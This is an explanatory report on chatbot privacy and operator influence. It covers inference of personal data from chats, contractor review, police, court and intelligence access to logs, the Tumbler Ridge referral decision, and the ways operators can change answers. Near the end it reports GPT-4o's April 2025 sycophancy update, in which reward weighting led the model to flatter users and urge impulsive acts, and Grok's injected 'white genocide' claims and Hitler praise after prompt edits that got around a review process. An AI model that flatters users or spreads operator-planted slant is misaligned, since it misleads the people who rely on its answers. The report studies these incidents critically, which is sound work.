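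OpenAI states in its policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. This promise covers only data that the law classes as sensitive. The company does estimate some users' ages, to give teenagers a suitable version of the service.

### Mental-health chats and memory

Chats about distress are among the most revealing, but they are hard to study because they are private. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulated chats in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from a national American health survey and had a Claude model play each person in a chat with a simulated support chatbot. They told the Claude model to speak briefly and treat personal details as private. Another model then read each chat and tried to recover 21 facts from the profile, including depression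 severity, medication, education and region.

The second model could recover 33% to 41% of each profile. When it inferred a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 chats exposed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, and 45% exposed all six. Long chats and chats by the most distressed people were no more revealing than the others.

Some disclosure is expected in a chat about mental health, but a single chat revealed a third or more of the profile even though the simulated person was trying to be discreet. The main weakness is that a model given the whole profile may drop more hints than a real patient would. This is less of a worry because the researchers found a similar overall amount of disclosure in transcripts of real counselling.

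A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions can also draw more personal information out of users than one that doesn't. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from American census data, who talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. The study kept the same kind of notes on the sessions in two versions of the simulation, but let the assistant consult them in only one. A model then inferred the users' attributes from each set of notes.

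By the later sessions, the notes from the assistant with memory revealed more about users than the notes from the one without, for all four models tested, and the gap generally grew with time. This happened because the assistant used what it remembered in its replies, which led users to disclose more. For example, a user might mention changing shifts. A few sessions later the assistant takes shift work for granted in its advice, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which also goes into the notes. Users' opening messages were equally revealing with and without memory, but after the assistant had replied, users of the version with memory stated or confirmed an attribute in 18.5% of their messages, compared with 12.1% for the version without.

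Users could not easily avoid giving the model information, because correcting a wrong guess revealed the right answer and declining to answer could be informative too. In runs where the simulated users were supposed to keep their attributes private, those without health insurance refused to discuss their coverage more often than insured users did, and a refusal shifted the model's next guess towards "not covered".

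Most of these conversations were between models. In a pilot with human participants, all eight did reveal more new attributes with memory switched on, but eight people are too few to show how large the effect is in real use.

Memory also made the assistant more helpful, so an operator has a good reason to offer it whether or not it wants the data. But much of the extra disclosure was avoidable. When Kaneko and colleagues instructed the assistant not to state or take for granted anything personal, the notes revealed about as much as they did without memory, and the assistant kept most of the gain in quality. The operator writes those instructions and could just as easily write ones that encourage users to reveal more.

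### The people who read the chats

People still read some chats. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September, used leaked documents to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. Part of the aim was to make ChatGPT flatter people less and stop it presenting itself as human.

The contractors did not see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live.

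OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a chat, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. When Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer until after the story appeared, and then pointed to a help page. OpenAI states on its consumer data page that authorised staff and outside companies may read chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review, which is difficult for someone asking about a medical symptom such as a lump.

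OpenAI removes the details with a model called Privacy Filter. The public version masks eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It found 98% of the items in a standard test, but OpenAI warns that it is "not an anonymization tool". It would mask the name Maya Chen, but none of the eight categories covers "I'm a nurse on nights and my son has epilepsy". OpenAI uses an adapted version internally, which may mask more. Still, the study by Zaman and Garimella shows that a good deal can remain in a chat after the obvious identifiers are removed.

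Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human reviewers, as it told 404 Media. Constantin adds that Anthropic does so only for users who have turned the setting on and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

A human reviewer is unlikely to read any one user's messages. If 500 contractors each read a message every ten seconds all day, they would see about 0.05% of the messages ChatGPT received daily in August 2025. The review matters more as a sign of how little users know about what happens to their conversations. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analysing them.

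### How a chatbot exposed a covert operation

People use chatbots for their work, including work they have reason to hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fraud network, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to deceive men looking for love. A few of its workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

In a more serious example from the same report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

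The user, a Chinese official, had also been asking ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Lyngaas writes in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the official had used ChatGPT like a diary. According to the reports, 300 people worked on influence operations in a single province, and other provinces had equivalent teams. They ran thousands of accounts, many fake, and used more than 100 tactics. In one case, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States. In another, they forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social media account taken down.

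OpenAI checked what it could against public sources. The progress report on Takaichi named a hashtag, which investigators found in use from late October on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. Another document described a false rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service reported such a rumour in 2023.

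OpenAI could not verify other claims, including the visit from fake immigration officials, and people who write reports on their own work have a reason to exaggerate. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed, since none of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

Even so, a private company had obtained an inside account of a state's covert activity without breaking into anything. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another covert campaign, probably from China, against American data centres. The people running it used ChatGPT to write their social media posts.

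OpenAI learned about the Chinese programme because one of the programme's officials happened to be among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and the reports were in plain language that any competent reader could follow. OpenAI banned the accounts and published what it had found, which most people outside the Chinese government would welcome. An operator with that many users could use the same access to read a competitor's plans, a journalist's notes or a regulator's draft of a rule about chatbots, and it would not have to publish anything.

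An organisation can protect itself by running its own models, so that its text never reaches an outside operator. The Chinese teams seem mostly to have done this, with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but it did not protect them when one official chose to edit with ChatGPT instead.

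## Who else can obtain the conversations?

OpenAI chose to publish what the Chinese official had typed into ChatGPT, but outsiders can also force a company to hand over a user's conversations. Police can demand them with a warrant, the other side in a lawsuit can ask a court for them, and an intelligence service can sometimes get them in secret. What they receive depends on how much the operator has stored and whether it can link the text to a person. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) adds that an assistant connected to someone's email or browser may also hold private messages, screenshots and login details, so a demand to one company can yield much more than the chats.

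### Police requests

American companies divide police requests into non-content requests, for account details such as the user's name, email address and payments, and content requests, for what the user and the chatbot wrote. OpenAI's (2026) rules for governments require American police to have at least a subpoena, which they can often get without a judge, to obtain account details. For conversations they need a warrant or its equivalent, and a judge should issue a warrant only if the police show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI may waive both requirements in an emergency where someone could die or be seriously hurt. It promises to tell users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or the case is exceptional.

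The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports, the third from its *Trust & transparency* page, and the last from an Anthropic report.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
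| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Both main kinds of request to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in a year and a half. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about two and a half times between February 2025 and the summer of 2026, so new users explain only part of the increase. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) had predicted that many more investigators would request records once they heard that a company holds useful ones and complies with valid orders.

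These requests still affect very few users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week that October, so police obtained the conversations of roughly one user in 9.5 million.

Anthropic provided data in response to both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts. OpenAI received nearly 40 times as many content requests. Claude's audience was a little under a quarter of ChatGPT's in May 2026, so the gap in requests is much larger than the gap in users. Investigators may think of ChatGPT first, but two requests are too few to support any firm explanation.

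These counts leave out chats that police find without the company's help. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism suspect who gave officers the passcode to a phone, where they found ChatGPT conversations about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

OpenAI's demand for a warrant is company policy, and it is unsettled how firmly American law backs it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search. But in 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records, because he had voluntarily given the information to a third party. If courts applied this "third-party doctrine" strictly, chat logs would have no constitutional protection, since users send every message to a company.

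The Court has since refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records. In *Carpenter* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of records from phone companies. In *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, they had obtained about two hours of records from Google. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location feature, but the Court held six to three that the police had still carried out a search, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The majority reasoned that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they don't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms.

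That reasoning would fit chatbots well, because their users also hand over information to get a service. But a commentary published by Best Lawyers cautions that *Chatrie* is about location and doesn't by itself establish a constitutional interest in what someone typed.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what email and cloud companies can disclose, may also protect chats. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act clearly covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what people send to a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer replies. Federal agents cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts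 to Grok.

A federal court in California found on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The dispute was over whether to keep some documents secret, so the finding doesn't settle whether the Act applies when police request conversations. If courts rejected both layers of protection, users would depend on each company's own rules, which vary. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy asks for "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without requiring a warrant for conversations.

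### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

In a reverse search, the police start with a detail from a company's records and ask the company whose it is, whereas with an ordinary warrant they start with a suspect and seek that person's records.

The first known case involving a chatbot came in 2025. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, were trying to identify the administrator of several hidden websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the exchanges. In one, the administrator had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September the agents obtained a warrant that described the user by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant required OpenAI to provide the person's name, login details, IP addresses and session history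 for April 2025, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant acceptable because the agents already had good reason to suspect whoever typed those words, and the long replies were so distinctive that they were very unlikely to appear in anyone else's account. By contrast, if police ask Google for everyone who searched for the address of a house that burned down, they may find not only the arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

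If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably use the same technique to list every account with a similar prompt. The digital-rights group EFF warns about searches for anyone who typed a politician's name, and Pfefferkorn warns about searches that touch on protest, abortion or immigration status. An operator could use a language model to find everyone who had asked how to end a pregnancy, whatever words they used. No chatbot company is publicly known to have received a demand for such a broad search.

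OpenAI requires a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, which could block a warrant that seeks unknown users. The company has not yet had to defend that rule in a public case. Google's experience suggests that the number of such warrants may grow quickly. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which ask whose phones were near a place at a certain time, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually moved the location records onto users' own phones, where it could no longer search them.

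American courts haven't settled how broad a reverse search may be. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", an open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court decided only that getting the data was a search, and left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

A reverse search is worth trying only if there is a reasonable chance that the person investigators want to identify used the service. ChatGPT meets that condition, since 44% of American adults say they use it. The same search on a chatbot with 200,000 users would usually find nobody.

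### Lawsuits

The other side in a lawsuit can often get a user's chats without involving the operator, by asking the court to make the user hand them over. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. A lawyer at the firm representing him said the messages did not affect the outcome, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The article also reports that *The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, probably an undercount because much evidence never becomes public.

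Litigants can also subpoena the operator. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands for user data that come through a California court or, for users in most of Europe, through the Irish and cross-border rules. It may object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user. Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring email companies from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but whether the Act covers chatbots is disputed. If it doesn't, it doesn't bar operators from giving chats to those litigants.

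Users can also lose control of their chats because of a lawsuit they aren't part of. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces them. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* recounts. The order covered output that OpenAI would normally have deleted, including at users' request. For months, chats that users deleted therefore disappeared from their view, but OpenAI kept storing them.

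That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The publishers also wanted to examine logs. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved their work and hand over only those, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's argument that it would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards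 that satisfied Wang. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with what remained.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output from before the company added a filter to block copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers are looking for copied articles and have no evident interest in the users, so the risk to any one person is small, although logs with the names removed could still identify someone. The orders matter more as a precedent, because they gave a company's opponents access to tens of millions of logs in a dispute about newspaper articles.

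Legal privilege normally keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court, but it generally doesn't cover chats with a chatbot, even on the same subject. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), government agents with a warrant found a defendant's legal questions to Claude on his computer. He said he had meant to share the exchanges with his lawyer, but the judge allowed the prosecution to use them, mainly because Claude is not a lawyer.

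Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the judge was wrong to dismiss the claim so quickly. Privilege already covers some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as an interpreter or an accountant, if the client needs their help to get legal advice. Courts have applied this even when the client chose the helper. A defendant whose overworked public defender has little time might similarly need a chatbot to organise the facts before a meeting. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a case, and in federal courts it covers what the parties write as well as what their lawyers do.

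Their argument would protect only a small share of chats. Some courts require the helper to be nearly indispensable, and a chatbot is often just convenient. Roth and Wexler also accept that a suspect's questions about hiding a crime should remain available as evidence. In June 2026, another defendant, in *United States v. Kim*, asked a court to block a warrant served on OpenAI for ChatGPT prompts he said were connected with getting legal advice.

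Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a broader "AI privilege" and has compared talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or lawyer. OpenAI would benefit, since people would probably confide more if they felt protected. For now, a woman who asks a chatbot about a lump under her arm has much weaker protection for that question than if she had asked her doctor.

### When the operator goes to the police

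Operators also report users on their own initiative. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. That is more than 800 times the number of content requests OpenAI received from governments. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to look for it.

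OpenAI has more discretion over whether to report threats of violence. It uses software to detect dangerous conversations, which staff may then review. If the reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", they may contact the police. In one Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it makes such reports.

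In its best-known case, OpenAI decided not to report a user to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). They considered telling the police, but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules required. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name.

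Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* states that about a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the chats and that some wanted to call the police, but that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is the victims' law firm and so has an interest in this account, though OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including pupils and teachers, sued in September. The new complaints allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that public relations played any part, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). British Columbia also sued that month. Its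 attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chats with the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

Those chats are due to become public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release on 3 December, rejecting OpenAI's request to keep all of the chats sealed. She noted that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in them.

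Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI also changed its rules, and will now consider a referral even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. The company had begun revising the rules with outside experts several months before her letter, so the change was probably under way before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and better detection of banned users who return.

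A report in June 2025 might have led to a police visit and perhaps prevented the attack, but nobody can know. Judging the decision fairly would also require knowing how many other accounts alarmed OpenAI's reviewers as much but belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

### False alarms among a billion users

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the law should require AI companies to report violent threats. If it did, it would matter a great deal how many of the people they reported were dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 10,000 of whom are planning violence, and an automated scan catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

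real threats flagged = 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

false alarms = 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

share of flags that are real = 9,000 ÷ 1,009,000 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 people flagged would be harmless, even though the scan correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users. The earlier search for people planning a strike gave better odds because one user in a thousand was a real target, compared with one in 100,000 here. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the scan could wrongly flag no more than about nine in every million harmless users.

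Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but 100 reviewers spending ten minutes on each flag would need most of a working year to check a million. Suppose they dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real threats. They would report about 8,100 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones to the police. The scan and the reviewers together would miss another 1,900 dangerous people.

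The invented figures favor the scan because they assume that many users are planning violence. If only 100 were, the same process would find 81 of them instead of 8,100, and would still send the police to 10,000 harmless people. OpenAI has said that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, and such a visit could be worse for someone in a mental-health crisis. People who feared a police visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts.

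A more capable model could lower the rate of false alarms, for instance by distinguishing a novelist's murder scene from a real plan, but the number of people wrongly flagged also depends on the number of users. With a million users and the same rates, the scan would wrongly flag about 1,000 people, few enough for a small team to check carefully.

### Intelligence services and foreign owners

Intelligence services can demand user data from companies without the user ever hearing about it. In the United States they can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to get conversations and account details, and national security letters to get limited information about who a user is. The government lets companies publish the totals only as broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported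 between 0 and 99 for all of 2024.

Both ranges include zero. If OpenAI's report is accurate, these powers affected fewer than 250 of its hundreds of millions of users in that half-year, which rules out bulk collection through formal orders to the company. The figures don't include data that an intelligence service takes by breaking into an operator's computers, as Amodei imagined, or by copying it on its way there.

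If the operator is foreign, its home state may also be able to obtain the conversations. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to this in January 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular around the world. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China. Within days, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italians' data, after they replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them.

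South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud business affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience. It had stopped sending the prompts by the time the findings came out. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful. She said the company had not shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to the European standard.

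These regulators established where the data went, but not that the Chinese state had read it. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but gave no public evidence. The concern rests mainly on what Chinese law allows. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. Officials need approval, but a company has little realistic chance of challenging them in an independent court. DeepSeek never receives the prompts that someone abroad types into a downloaded copy of its model, so the Chinese authorities cannot get them from the company.

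The United States has far-reaching powers over its own companies too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider served with a valid order must produce data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish company and tells foreign police to go through Irish legal channels, but its American parent company may still have to produce the data under an American order if it controls that data. Section 702 of FISA, in the version Congress passed in 2024, lets the government compel communications companies to help it monitor foreigners outside the country. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but the government does not need a separate warrant for each person.

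A ChatGPT user in Berlin therefore has some of the same reasons for concern as a DeepSeek user there, and the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. The main difference is in the checks on the state's access to the logs. American companies can challenge orders in court and publish at least a range for the number they receive, and journalists and legislators can criticise how the government uses its powers. These checks work only if the company is willing to resist. Pfefferkorn has asked whether Altman's close ties to the Trump administration might affect how OpenAI responds to federal demands.

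## How can an operator change what everyone is told?

A government with influence over an operator might want to change the chatbot's answers as well as see the operator's logs. The operator's owner, its managers or a single employee might also want to change the answers. The table lists the main ways to do this. Companies publish little about which staff can change what, so the last column is partly inference.

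| Lever | What it changes | Time to take effect | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | Minutes to hours | One employee with access |
| Post-training | The model's habits | Weeks to prepare, about a day to release | A training team and whoever approves the launch |
| Search | Which web pages reach the model | Hours to days | Staff who run the search software |
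| Refusal and omission | Which subjects the chatbot avoids | Hours for a filter, longer for training | Policy and safety staff |
| Suggested questions and news digests | Which subjects come up at all | Hours | Product staff |
| Memory | Which users get which answer | At once, for users with stored facts | Product staff |

### Instructions, sources and silences

The quickest way for an operator to change what everyone is told is to edit the system prompt, because it is just text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) draws on 1,309 system prompts, some published by companies and many extracted by users. The nine from Anthropic averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, so a reader could easily miss one new sentence. Most companies keep their prompts confidential, and some instruct the model not to reveal them.

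Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people. About 43% knew that chatbots had such instructions, and another 45% had suspected it. Most participants (84%) saw risks in system prompts, and biased worldviews worried them most. Most also favored some transparency (89%) and some control (79%), but only 8% wanted to edit the prompts freely. Because most participants used AI at least weekly, the general public may know less about system prompts than they did.

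An operator can also change answers through search, without altering the model. It can favour some websites, exclude others or instruct the model to distrust particular ones. The search-ranking experiments suggest that the order of results can shift opinions even when people can open every page. Someone who reads only a chatbot's answer may never see the pages the search left out.

Refusals depend on the operator's choices too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia articles and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, though both come from OpenAI. According to Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* ("Grok for the Republicans, GPT for the Democrats"), ordinary chatbots declined to give political advice before the American elections of 2026, while models that developers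 accessed directly took sides. Users can at least see a refusal, but they have no reason to suspect anything if a chatbot answers and leaves out the best argument against a policy.

Many chatbots suggest follow-up questions, and some offer news digests. An operator could use either to raise subjects that users had not asked about. After a conversation about rent, for example, the chatbot might suggest "How would rent control affect me?" or "Why does rent control fail?", the second of which assumes that rent control fails. Most conversations have no natural place for a political message, and these features would partly solve that problem. None of the incidents below involved suggested questions or news digests.

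A chatbot's memory of its users would let the operator send different messages to different people. An instruction could apply only to users whose saved notes mention a certain industry or a closely contested district. If two friends compared their answers and noticed a difference, there would be an innocent explanation, since chatbots with memory routinely adapt to each user.

### The update that flattered everyone

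In post-training, an answer's score, or reward, usually combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. The score depends on how much weight each signal gets. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan and the training software scores two possible replies.

| Reply | Correctness | User approval | Total if correctness counts for 80% | Total if each counts for 50% |
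|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training makes the honest reply more likely under the first weighting and the flattering reply more likely under the second, even though nobody has told the model to flatter.

OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Together, these changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In some cases memory made this worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

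OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. It had not announced the change, because it expected users to find it subtle. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used it during those few days.

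There is no sign that OpenAI wanted this result, and it acted quickly to undo it. But its checks had failed to stop the update, which did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. If a change that affected conversations on every subject could pass those checks, a slight slant on one political issue probably could too. The incident does not show that OpenAI could have produced such a slant precisely, since it was trying to improve the model and made it flatter users instead.

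### Grok and its owner

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers many questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. So outsiders have noticed changes in Grok that they might have missed in a chatbot that people use only in private.

In February 2025, users discovered that a new line in Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture. The instruction must have been deliberate, but there is no public evidence that Musk asked for it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April, Grok's answers about the two men were still milder than before, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged.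 The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control, but an ordinary model update could also explain the milder answers.

For several hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics, then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Another user who asked about a picture of a dog got a similar reply.

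xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

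By xAI's account, someone intended to change Grok's answers on a political subject. The company did not say who or why. Musk had earlier accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily. The person might have been following Musk's wishes, guessing at them or acting for other reasons. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject, but chatbots can invent such explanations. Whoever wrote the instruction probably didn't intend it to affect answers about baseball, and a more capable model might have made the claim only in conversations about South Africa, where it would have attracted much less attention.

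Events in the summer of 2025 give better evidence of Musk's own intentions. In June, after a user complained about Grok's answer on right-wing violence, Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Another time, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida.

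*The New York Times* tested the effect of xAI's edits by asking Grok 41 political questions with system prompts the company had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives the example of a question about whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose. Under the 6 July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

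By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The newspaper also tested a business version of Grok without these instructions and found it much more neutral, which suggests that the prompt caused most of the slant.

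These tests show what the edits did, and Musk's promises show that he wanted such changes, but neither shows who wrote each instruction. Fortune (2025) considered it unclear in early July whether Musk was driving the changes. The edits were also hard to control. In early July, after the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and deleted the line on 9 July, but added a similar one three days later, according to the prompt history that Neumann and colleagues examined.

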